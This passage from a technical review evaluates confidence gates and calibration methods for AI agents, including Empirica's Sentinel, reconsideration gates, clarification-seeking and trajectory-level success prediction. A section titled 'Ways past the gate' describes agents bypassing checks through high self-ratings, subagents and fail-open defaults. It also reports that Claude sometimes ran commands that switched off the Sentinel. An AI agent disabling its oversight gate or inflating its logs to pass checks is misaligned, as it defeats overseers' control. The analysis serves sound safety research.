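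Empirica doesn't calculate a gap for work on someone else's machine, because the local software can't detect the changes. It has the agent declare such work as "remote-ops" and leaves the agent's self-assessment as it is. This is an honest way to handle missing evidence, but it means nothing checks the self-assessment when the agent is changing a customer's system.

When there is a gap, Empirica adds a note to the next PREFLIGHT. In Van Assche's example, the note includes advice to be more cautious with *know* estimates and "less cautious with uncertainty estimates". The agent had reported too little uncertainty, so it should report more, but a model could easily interpret "less cautious" as permission to report less. Stating the direction of the error, as in "your uncertainty ratings were 0.25 too low", would avoid this ambiguity.

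### Evidence that arrives after the edit

With the thresholds from version 1.6.0, a *know* rating of 0.85 easily passes the gate, while the evidence-based estimate of 0.62 would have failed. But that estimate comes partly from testing the edit itself, so it isn't available when the gate decides whether to allow the edit, and the gap measured in one cycle can only influence the next.

It does so through both the note and the thresholds. The Sentinel adapts the thresholds to the agent's track record, according to Empirica's *Epistemic Transaction Planning*, a guide that the agent reads. The guide describes that record mainly in terms of working habits, such as logging findings and committing changes to Git regularly.

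A simpler correction would subtract the last measured gap from the agent's next rating. After an overclaim of 0.23, the agent would need to rate *know* at 0.93 to clear a floor of 0.70. But in a second example from Van Assche's *Measuring What Your AI Learned*, the agent claimed 0.82 and the evidence supported 0.49. Subtracting that gap of 0.33 would raise the required rating to 1.03, and the gate would never open again. The correction would also assume that an agent overrates itself equally before and after the work, since Empirica measures the gap on POSTFLIGHT ratings while the gate uses CHECK ratings.

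The full test suite provides the most useful evidence, but according to the planning guide, it runs only when the agent completes a goal, while linting and complexity checks run at the end of every cycle. A large goal may take two or three cycles, so the agent can pass the gate several times before a failing test affects its record. The comparison also doesn't include changes that the agent hasn't committed to Git.

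This delay matters more when an action cannot be undone. A developer can usually revert a bad edit in Git, so it may be reasonable to let the agent edit first and test afterwards. But if the agent mistakenly sends an email or deletes a live database, the evidence comes too late to prevent the harm.

The delay also matters less for what the agent tells the user, because tests that run after an edit can still run before the agent says "the login bug is fixed". By then the software could have the stated confidence, the evidence and the gap between them, and could block the unhedged claim if tests were failing. Empirica can already do part of this. Since version 1.9.0, a goal can include a condition, such as a test pass rate of at least 95%, which the software evaluates at POSTFLIGHT. To block unhedged claims, the software would also have to check the wording of the agent's report against that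 result.

Some other tools use evidence available before the agent acts. Bernstein's *Empirical confidence from outcome history* describes a module that records how often each type of agent has succeeded at each kind of decision, and requires a minimum number of recorded outcomes. The resulting estimate accounts for little of what makes the present task unusual. VRE, a Python library, checks whether a knowledge graph written in advance by people covers the concepts involved in an action. It blocks the action if the graph doesn't cover them, but it doesn't check whether the graph is correct.

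### Ways past the gate

The Sentinel relies on the agent's ratings, so Empirica includes some checks on them. If an agent claims a *know* of 0.80 without logging any findings or open questions, CHECK flags the assessment as rushed. Empirica also sets a minimum duration for the investigation. These rules catch an agent that skips the investigation, but not one that investigates the wrong files and logs plausible findings about them.

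An agent that rates itself highly enough at PREFLIGHT can start editing immediately without passing CHECK, so an overconfident agent is more likely to avoid scrutiny. Subagents, which an agent launches to handle parts of a task, also bypass the parent agent's gate.

If the gate itself fails, Empirica allows the action by default, though since version 1.9.2 users can choose to have it blocked. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) argues for blocking whenever a check is mandatory. It describes a scanner meant to inspect code before Git accepted it. The scanner crashed, but the script around it lost the error and reported success, so Git treated the missing check as a pass. Empirica's default prevents a faulty hook from stopping all work during development, but it also means that a completed edit doesn't prove the gate approved it.

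Empirica's instructions to the model used to contain commands for switching off the Sentinel, and Claude sometimes ran them. Version 1.6.0 replaced the commands with tables and warnings not to execute them.

### Whether tests measure knowledge

A test shows whether code behaves as the test's author expected, which is only loosely related to what the agent knows. An agent can make the tests pass with a lucky change it doesn't understand, or understand the code well and still see failures that were there before it started.

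An example in Van Assche's articles shows how loosely the corrected rating is tied to the test results. An agent rates *know* at 0.90, and the evidence consists of 42 passed tests, three failures, two linter warnings and a record of the investigation. Van Assche concludes that the true value is probably about 0.75. But the pass rate is 93%, which is higher than the agent's own rating, so the 0.75 must come from a judgement about what the three failures imply.

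Someone would have to recalibrate such a score against the outcomes of many earlier tasks to turn it into actual confidence. Without that step, the 0.23 gap between 0.85 and 0.62 doesn't mean that the agent was 23 points too confident of success, because nobody has matched either scale to a success rate. The gap may still show a trend within one project.

Some of the evidence also depends on the agent itself. In the example with a *know* rating of 0.82, the sources include the agent's own log and measures of documents and prose quality, but no test results. Logged findings count towards the estimate of *know*, so an agent may be able to raise it by writing more log entries.

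Van Assche also describes an agent that rates its understanding of some login code at 0.85 but never checks how the program handles simultaneous requests, where a fault will appear under heavy load. He argues from this case that self-assessment can't reveal what an agent never thought to investigate. But ordinary tests would also miss the fault unless they simulated simultaneous requests. The agent often writes the tests itself, so the same oversight can affect both its self-rating and its test score, leaving the gap between them close to zero.

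A newer feature has a better-defined measure because it scores probabilities of events that the software can observe. Before starting, the agent can state the probability that each check will pass, and the software computes a Brier score from the results. However, the score excludes postponed checks, and the full tests are postponed until the goal is complete. In most cycles the score therefore covers forecasts about linting and code complexity, which matter less to the user than whether the program works.

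Version 1.8.0 also lets the agent review the observations and submit its own "grounded" ratings with a written explanation. This is partly justified because a count of linter warnings is a poor measure of understanding, and the agent may know why a test failed. But it makes the number meant to check the agent's self-assessment depend partly on that self-assessment. A gate should therefore use a gap calculated from the raw observations, which Empirica stores separately.

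### Whether the gate helps

The documentation for version 1.6.0 states that the thresholds of 0.70 and 0.35 reliably predict success, and that the 13 scales came from more than 600 working sessions. It doesn't give success rates for sessions above and below the thresholds, or compare agents with and without the gate. Van Assche reports that calibration scores are usually between 0.10 and 0.30. These scores show that agents' ratings differ from his evidence, but not that the gate improves their work.

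Even a shrinking gap would be weak evidence that an agent had improved, because the agent could learn to predict Empirica's score more accurately while making just as many mistakes.

A useful experiment would give the same model the same tasks with no gate, with Empirica, and with a simpler gate that only requires the agent to read relevant files before editing. Including the simpler gate would help show whether any benefit comes from the ratings or just from reading first. *GateGuard*, another hook for Claude, takes this simpler approach. It requires the agent to provide facts it has to search the code to find, such as a list of every file that imports the module it wants to change, rather than say whether it is sure.

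### Testing a change before adopting it

When an agent proposes a change to itself, software can test the change before adopting it, which removes the timing problem. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a gate that does this in Antahkarana, an open runtime (software that runs agents and controls what they may do).

The gate adopts only changes that strictly improve verified accuracy and pass adversarial safety tests. Confidence doesn't affect the decision. The improver can't edit the acceptance criteria, the gate can't rely only on old tests, and the runtime must be able to undo any adopted change in one step.

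In a trial with a small model, the runtime adopted a strategy the system had proposed for itself, and accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected a second candidate that only made the model more confident and a third that made it less accurate. Soni points out that a gate adopting anything that looked better would have accepted both.

The rejection of the overconfident candidate follows almost directly from the design. The gate doesn't measure confidence, so a candidate that changes only its confidence ties with the existing system, and a tie isn't enough to pass. The trial confirms that the code applies this rule. A harder test would be a candidate that had learned to do well on the acceptance questions without improving elsewhere. Soni also acknowledges that the results come from his own test suite and that the accuracy gain comes from a single run with specific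 models.

He did check the gate's logic thoroughly in a small model. The five rules held for all 72 possible inputs, and the checker caught five versions of the gate that he had deliberately broken, one for each rule. Testing a checker on broken versions is a good way to notice when it has stopped working, like the commit scanner that reported success after crashing.

Antahkarana has a separate set of six rules (INV-16 to INV-21) for answers and the records behind them. The runtime holds several candidate answers and gives them positive or negative weights, so that supporting and contradicting evidence can cancel out. It then chooses one answer, or abstains if the resulting confidence is below a set minimum. The confidence values must form a proper probability distribution, and the evidence for an answer must be external and cited, so the system can't use its own judgement as a source. The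 remaining rules cover tamper-evident records, the types of data involved, and the procedure for selecting evidence.

This sets a minimum for actual confidence but does not separately measure how confident the answer sounds. The rule about probabilities guarantees that they are consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong, so Soni measured calibration instead of trying to prove it. On his benchmark, the calibration error fell from 42 points to 29.

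An error of 29 points is still nearly three times the 0.10 tolerance used earlier for the gap rule. Soni attributes the improvement to abstention on cases the system can't support, but he doesn't report what share of cases the system still answers. A system can lower its calibration error by declining the questions on which it is most overconfident, without changing its confidence in the answers it still gives.

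## Agents that deliberate, search or ask when confidence is low

An agent that abstains whenever it is unsure makes fewer mistakes but leaves work undone. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) describe software that lets an agent act at once when it reports high confidence. Otherwise, the software makes the agent reconsider before acting, using the agent's own explanation of why it is unsure.

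The method needs no training and works with closed models. It checks actions, such as opening a drawer or sending a search query, rather than claims. Its gate uses only the model's stated confidence and doesn't estimate actual confidence, so it can't measure the gap between the two.

### From a doubt to a new action

At each step, the model proposes an action, rates its confidence in it from 0 to 1, and explains the rating, including what information might be missing. The software runs the action if the rating is at or above a threshold, which is 0.85 by default.

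If it is below, the software sets the proposal aside and sends the explanation back to the model with an instruction to address those concerns. The model makes three new attempts, with random sampling switched on, and can revise each of them up to three times. The software then scores every action the attempts proposed:

score of an action = (sum of the confidences of the attempts that chose it) / 3

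Suppose two attempts produce "go to the shelf", with confidences of 0.85 and 0.80, and the third produces "examine the desk" with 0.95. The shelf scores 0.55 and the desk 0.32, so the agent goes to the shelf, even though the attempt with the highest confidence produced "examine the desk".

To save computation, the agent can work with only its last five steps in view. If the winning score is still below the threshold, the software loads the full history and repeats the process once. An action that only two of the three attempts support can't score above 0.67, so the reload happens unless all three agree. After that, the agent carries out the winning action however low its score, with no option to decline.

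The software also stores each action's confidence and explanation in the agent's memory, so a doubt such as "I haven't seen the lamp yet" remains available to the agent at later steps.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated house must examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The bowl is on the desk, but the lamp is somewhere else. An ordinary agent used all 50 of its allowed steps picking up the bowl, putting it down and looking at the desk. The gated agent was about to look at the desk again, with a confidence of 0.80, and explained that the lamp wasn't there and that another look was unlikely to help. After the new attempts, it went to a shelf instead. It later found the lamp on a dresser and finished the task in ten actions.

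### How much reconsidering helps

The main tests used 140 tasks each from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table below shows the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Checks its action at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Six attempts at every step, majority vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
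| Doubts kept in memory, no gate | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Gate, doubts not kept in memory | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Gate and memory | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the gate. With memory added, the agent completed only two more household tasks and six more shopping tasks than with the gate alone. The gate also beat the majority vote, which used six attempts at every step, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the improvement.

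On the household tasks, the full system completed 20 that the ordinary agent had failed (39% of that agent's failures) and failed five that the ordinary agent had completed (6% of its successes). In one of those five, the system had correctly found a pen on a desk, but its confidence fell just below the threshold. Its reflection then raised the possibility that the pen might be a pencil, and it went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

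Zhang and colleagues also added the gate to a research system that writes long reports, where it checks the plan before any searches run. For a report on Japan's elderly consumers, the first plan had four queries and a confidence of 0.88, and the model flagged a need for official population projections and more detail on each type of spending. The revised plan had nine queries and a confidence of 0.96. With Gemini-2.5-Pro as both the system's model and the judge, the overall score on 100 research tasks rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.0.

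### The effect of the threshold

A separate set of runs varied the threshold. All but one of their success rates were above the 74.3% in the main results, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

| Threshold | Steps reconsidered, full history | Success, full history | Success, last five steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 72.9% |
| 0.85 | 35.5% | 87.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.90 | 77.3% | 92.1% | 87.1% |
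| 0.95 | 82.8% | 90.0% | 88.6% |

A higher threshold helped most when the agent could see only its last five steps. With the full history, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 brought no further gain.

The share of steps reconsidered more than doubles when the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.90, probably because models tend to report a few round values. In the bowl example, most ratings were 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90, so a small change in the threshold can move many actions across it.

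The published counts of model calls seem too low. With the full history, the count for each threshold almost exactly equals the number of steps reconsidered, although each reconsideration involves at least three new attempts. If each first proposal takes one call and each reconsideration takes three, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increases the total from about 5,800 calls to 9,000. At the higher threshold, the agent completes six more of the 140 tasks.

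### What a second estimate would change

The gate can't catch an action that the model wrongly rates at 0.90. It compares several attempts only after the reported confidence falls below the threshold, so agreement between attempts doesn't affect which actions it rechecks.

In its log from the bowl task, the ordinary agent rated its confidence at 0.85 or above for 22 of its 50 actions, including the last seven, when it had been stuck for more than 40 steps. A gate at the default threshold would have let all 22 through. The gated agent escaped because it happened to report doubt early.

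Reconsidering also raised reported confidence in at least 91% of cases at every threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that the rise was often larger in tasks that went on to fail, partly because successful tasks tended to start with high confidence. They call the worst cases "delusional confirmation", in which the model invents a plausible solution to its own doubt and then reports high confidence in it. The agent then stores the higher confidence score in memory.

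A gate with an independent estimate of actual confidence would compare it with the model's stated confidence before the action runs. Suppose the model reports 0.90 confidence in looking at the desk again, but only two of five fresh samples propose that action, and past actions with so little agreement have helped about half the time. The gap is about 0.40, so a gate with a tolerance of 0.10 would block the action.

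This would nearly double the number of calls, because with the full history and a threshold of 0.85, about 1,800 steps passed without a second check, and each would need three extra samples. A designer could reserve the samples for actions that are hard to undo. The software could also use evidence it already has, such as repeated observations. In the bowl task, the simulation kept returning the same description of the desk, and a simple counter of repeats would have detected the loop. Such a counter also works when every sample misses the same problem.

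### Three requests that need different remedies

Thinking again helps only if the agent already has what it needs to find a better answer. The agent might report 0.50 confidence for each of these requests about an imaginary company, but none of them calls for more thought.

| Request | What is missing | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| "What is Acme's share price now?" | A fact newer than the model's training data | A search |
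| "Buy me some Acme shares" | The number of shares the user wants | A question to the user |
| "Will Acme's share price be higher in a year?" | A fact that doesn't exist yet | A hedge, ideally with a probability |

An agent can't tell from a single confidence number which remedy to use. The earlier comparison of searching and hedging assumed that a search would raise the chance of being right to 0.92. That might hold for the first request, but no search can reveal how many shares the user wants or what next year's price will be.

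### Flagging doubt during reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a fixed marker in its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. A probe then reads the model's activations around the marker to determine whether to trigger a search. The first marker appeared at many different points in the model's responses, so a search could in principle supply the fact before the model settles on an answer.

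In training, a right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and scores 0 with it. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the marker doesn't change it, the average score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. This is another threshold like the one in Chow's rule, though Guo and colleagues present the rewards only as an order of preference. A further penalty discourages using the marker more than twice.

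Before training, the marker and probe together flagged 128 of 848 wrong answers (15%). After training, they flagged 576 of 653 (88%). About 17% of the flagged answers were right.

Much of this signal was already in the model before training. Without any marker, a probe on the untrained model caught 86% of wrong answers, compared with 88% for the trained system. But training did make the unflagged answers more reliable, with 72% right compared with 65% for the probe alone.

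Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5% on average over six sets of questions. But the grader read only the final answer line, and the untrained model produced one in only 59% of its responses. When it did, about 30% of its answers were right, so most of the gain may come from better formatting.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the marker could guide searches, using 500 questions from each of five sets. They compared it with a second version of the model, trained to state its confidence after answering, with a reward algebraically the same as in RLCR. In this test, every model answered, could search once, and then answered again, so a search didn't interrupt the reasoning.

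| Method | Questions searched | Right answers (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always search | 100% | 28.4% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier selective method | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |
| Trained confidence after the answer | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Always searching can reduce accuracy. On the trivia questions, it cut the share of right answers from 54.8% to 43.0%, presumably because poor search results displaced facts the model already knew. With the trained marker triggering searches, the model searched for 34% of the questions and answered 66.6% of all the questions correctly.

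Confidence stated after the answer did slightly better overall than the marker, with fewer searches. The test is therefore no reason to prefer a signal during reasoning, though the timing of such a signal is the marker's main advantage and the test didn't use it. The first two rows appear to use an untrained model, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing well when to search.

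### Deciding when to ask the user

A shopping agent may have low confidence because many products look alike, or because the user said only "find me a shirt". *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates these causes by asking the model for two numbers. *Action confidence* is how sure the agent is that its next action will help, and *request uncertainty* is how much the user has left unsaid.

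The usual distinction in statistics, between randomness in the world and gaps in knowledge, doesn't separate these cases well. Matsnev cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the same uncertainty can count as either. If the agent has to choose a shirt now, it can't find out the user's size, but if it can ask a question, the size is only a gap in its knowledge.

The agent rates how unclear the request is before it chooses an action. A rating of 0 means the request has one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't mention, and 1 means essential details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the prompt instructs the agent to ask for clarification. Software should enforce this rule, because a model can output a high rating and still not ask.

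To test the method, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld, such as a product's colour or the object to be moved. If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full version. He ran five models on about 100 tasks from each benchmark and measured how well they chose when to ask. The measure was the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's questions that were needed) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks it asked about).

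| Method | Household tasks, average F1 | Shopping tasks, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence number | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One number, kept in memory | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking every time (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate number clearly improves on a single one. But an agent that asked about every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The method only matches that score on household tasks and falls below it on shopping.

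The F1 score favors an agent that always asks, because it doesn't count correct decisions not to ask when a request is complete. Such an agent makes the right decision in only half of the tasks. Matsnev's method made the right decision in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks.

The shopping average combines very different results. GLM-4.7 decided correctly in 72% of tasks and GPT-OSS-120B in 21%. GPT-OSS-120B asked about roughly a quarter of the incomplete requests and more than three quarters of the complete ones, so its request uncertainty was a worse guide than chance to when it should ask in these tasks.

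The best threshold also depends on the model, so a designer would have to tune it for each one. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on household tasks, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88.

Matsnev also argues that rating more kinds of uncertainty distracts the agent from its task. Average success over all five benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one number to 27.8% when the agent kept its doubts in memory, and to 27.0% with the second number added. These differences could be chance, since each average covers about 2,500 runs and the standard error of a difference is about 1.3 points. Some individual drops were larger, such as GPT-5.1's fall from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites with the two-number prompt. In runs that failed only with that prompt, the agent often spent much of its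 reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

The middle figure also serves as an outside test of the memory in Zhang and colleagues' system, and suggests that remembering doubts doesn't help every model. It helped GPT-5.1, which completed 41.8% of ordinary shopping tasks with the memory and 31.9% without it. But GPT-5.1 remained overconfident with all three methods, with calibration errors between 24 and 66 points, so it is risky for a gate to rely on reported confidence alone.

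### Doubt about the source

An agent that searches must also decide whether to trust what it finds. *Know When to Trust the Skill* (Unlu, 2026) describes MESA-S, a design that separates the agent's confidence in its own knowledge from its confidence in an outside source. An agent that is unsure when a bridge opened should normally consult a source, but its uncertainty doesn't make an anonymous forum post reliable.

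MESA-S deals mainly with *skills*, which are written procedures or scripts that an agent can load. Each skill has a short card that describes when to use it, how far to trust its source and how to run a preliminary test that uses few resources. The agent runs the test first and loads the full skill only if its own knowledge falls short. Unlu gives a formula that weighs the two confidences against resource use, but his implementation doesn't calculate it. Instead, he uses a structured prompt to instruct the model to follow the same logic.

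He tested the prompt on 150 fixed items with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A third of the items tested whether the model correctly chose when to look something up, such as a current share price. Another third offered it relevant but outdated or malicious skills, including a harmful date calculator. The rest tested whether it correctly chose when to check an answer. The full design scored 100%, compared with 33% for direct answers.

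Removing the trust check lowered the score on the skill items from 100% to 50%, and removing the preliminary test lowered it to 80%. Removing the separation between the two confidences, which is the central idea of MESA-S, changed nothing. Unlu acknowledges that his items can't show a benefit from the separation, so it remains untested.

One proposal divides doubt further, into five types: randomness in the task, missing knowledge, missing context, disagreement over values, and input unlike anything in the training data. Software would measure each type and use fixed thresholds to decide whether the model should answer, abstain, ask for clarification or hand the request to someone else. Detecting unfamiliar input matters because a model can be confidently wrong about it. The proposal has no experimental results. It also depends on finding signals inside the model that training hasn't distorted,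 and it isn't clear that real models contain them.

### Knowing when the evidence is enough

An agent that searches also has to decide when to stop. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that scores this decision. A language model labels each set of search results as clear or unclear, and as sufficient or insufficient. The ideal agent answers if and only if it has found results that are both clear and sufficient.

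They tested the small model Qwen-2.5-7B and four search agents trained with reinforcement learning, all from 2025 or earlier and far behind current systems. The table shows the share of all runs with each of two kinds of failure, for the untrained model and two of the trained agents.

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
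| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Search-R1 gave the fewest unsupported answers but most often failed to answer when it could have. SeekBench also combines premature answering and excessive caution into a single calibration error, which was 0.33 for the untrained model, 0.30 for ASearcher and 0.32 for Search-R1. These scores are close even though the three agents behave very differently, so a designer should look at the two failures separately.

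The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with evidence labelled clear and sufficient, and 8.4% of the time without such evidence. A gate that allowed plain assertions whenever the evidence had this label would allow far too many errors, because about two thirds of those answers were wrong. The gate would also need to estimate how likely the agent is to use the evidence correctly.

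The labels may be part of the problem, because they are based on whether search results answer the search query rather than the user's question. Suppose someone asks who designed the oldest bridge in a novelist's home town. If the first search finds the town's name, its results count as sufficient, although the agent still has no information about the bridge.

SeekBench also shows that after a poor search result, agents found good evidence fastest when they refined the query or asked a follow-up question. Repeating the same query helped very little. A gate that sends an agent back to search could therefore require a new query and not count a repeated one as fresh evidence.

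## Estimating an agent's actual chance of success on a long task

When an agent reports "I've fixed the login bug" after forty steps, the claim depends on all forty. To check it, a gate needs an estimate of the probability that the whole task succeeded. This is harder to estimate than the chance that a single answer is right, because small risks build up from step to step, tools return errors and outdated information that the model's own signals don't reflect, and nobody knows the outcome until the work is over.

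### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose each step has a 95% chance of going right, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success over ten steps is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and over fifty steps it is about 0.08. An agent can be justifiably confident in every step and still fail four ten-step tasks out of ten.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases. By the same reasoning, a task with ten steps, each with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95%, can have a success rate anywhere from 50%, if no two failures coincide, to 95%, if all ten steps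 always fail together.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Lin and colleagues found that correct steps tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' success rates gave too low an estimate beyond the first few steps. Multiplying also fails for agents that can undo their mistakes, because one wrong step no longer ruins the result.

An agent can go from underestimating its chance of success to overestimating it as it works. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps and state at each step how likely its final answer was to be right. Its average estimate was 17 points below the success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth, because the runs that lasted that long were mostly failing and the agent's estimates didn't reflect this. The overall calibration error of 12.5 points doesn't show this change. A formula that used only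 the step number had an error of 4.6 points, although it was slightly worse at ranking the runs by their chance of success.

### Asking the agent before, during and after

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models for such estimates on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks required changing 107 lines across four files on average. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

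After each model attempted the tasks, separate agents running the same model estimated the chance of success. One saw only the task and the original code, one reviewed the finished patch, and one had instructions to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. None could run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
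| Average estimate beforehand | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC beforehand | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but its reviews predicted 77%. For all three models, estimates made beforehand distinguished success from failure better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these three differences in discrimination is statistically significant. The paper says that earlier estimates "tend" to discriminate better, but Kaddour and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR website omits that qualifier.

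Their explanation is that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during the work were no better at predicting failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more in runs that later succeeded. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

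The bug hunt reduced overconfidence but cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. With GPT, it lowered estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount. Rescaling the ordinary reviews reduced GPT's calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug hunt. But the AUROC stays at 0.58, so most of the rescaled estimates would presumably be near 35%, and a gate would block almost every unhedged claim.

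A second model's opinion didn't help much either. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction about whether the attempt would succeed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An AUROC calculated over many tasks can be high even if the score contains no information about the current attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at the same task the same score.

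On 80,036 real coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945. When the researchers compared early parts of successful and failed attempts at the same task, the monitors they tested, including probes, mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In replays with a fixed computing budget, stopping unpromising runs early helped only if the monitor's score was about 0.84 to 0.93.

A gate on claims can still legitimately use difficulty as evidence, like any other past record. But if difficulty is the gate's only information about the harder task, it will also hedge the claim about the one attempt that succeeded.

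In runs by 17 models, the success rate of a model's other attempts at the same task predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.894. Adding information from the whole current run raised the AUROC to 0.923. A record of past attempts is therefore very useful, but most agents don't have one because users rarely give them the same task repeatedly.

### Token probabilities from the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which estimates success from the token probabilities at every step of a finished run. HTC condenses these probabilities into 48 numbers that describe how the model's confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression, trained on runs already marked right or wrong, then turns the 48 numbers into a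 probability of success. The table compares a reduced version, which drops the numbers that contribute little, with the agent's stated confidence on three of the eight question sets.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated → HTC | AUROC, stated → HTC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 12 → 7 points | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45 → 10 points | 0.59 → 0.71 |
| HLE (expert-level exam) | 66 → 3 points | 0.61 → 0.64 |

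On HLE the calibration error almost disappears, but the AUROC hardly changes. HTC mostly learned that the agent usually fails these questions and learned little about which ones it gets right. The 3-point calibration error also depends on the accuracy of the language model that marked the answers, which agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked.

HTC has few weights to fit, so it works with little data. On SimpleQA, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs.

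Zhang, Xiong and Wu also tested whether a formula fitted to one set of questions works on another. A formula fitted to SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one fitted to HotpotQA. But a formula fitted to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had a calibration error of 50 points on HLE, compared with 3 for one fitted to HLE. Both ranked the runs equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.64, but a cut-off chosen on MMLU-Pro would have been useless on HLE.

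Training on a wider mix of questions lowered the error on GAIA, a set of difficult tasks for agents with tools. A formula fitted to seven sets of questions had an error of 12 points, compared with 14 for one fitted to GAIA directly. However, the formula fitted to GAIA was better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.65.

### Activations during the run

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the model's activations instead, with two methods. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics* (LTD) measures how far the activations move between successive points in the run, such as from the model's reasoning to its chosen command. The *Action Representation Probe* (ARP) averages the activations at the end of each command, compresses the result to 64 numbers, and uses a logistic regression to predict success.

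The test used three small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model attempted 200 Linux shell tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, with at most ten turns per task. This gives nine combinations of model and environment, and the averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
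| Average token probability, recalibrated | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.2 to 11.2 points |
| HTC | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.80 | 2.0 to 10.7 points |
| LTD | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 2.5 to 10.9 points |
| ARP | 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 2.4 to 7.0 points |

ARP had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in eight of the nine combinations, and LTD had both in the ninth. Both methods use activations. On average, though, LTD discriminated no better than HTC, which doesn't need access to them. LTD or ARP had the lowest calibration error in only three combinations. Recalibrated token probability had a calibration error of just 0.2 points for one model on Python, but its AUROC there was 0.52, so it was close to the constant agent in the earlier table.

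Each model attempted each task only once, so the test can't separate a task's difficulty from the quality of the attempt. ARP's advantage may come only from detecting hard tasks better. This is plausible because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that probes scored near chance on repeated attempts, although they tested early parts of runs and Mammen and colleagues used complete runs.

### Training on the final outcome

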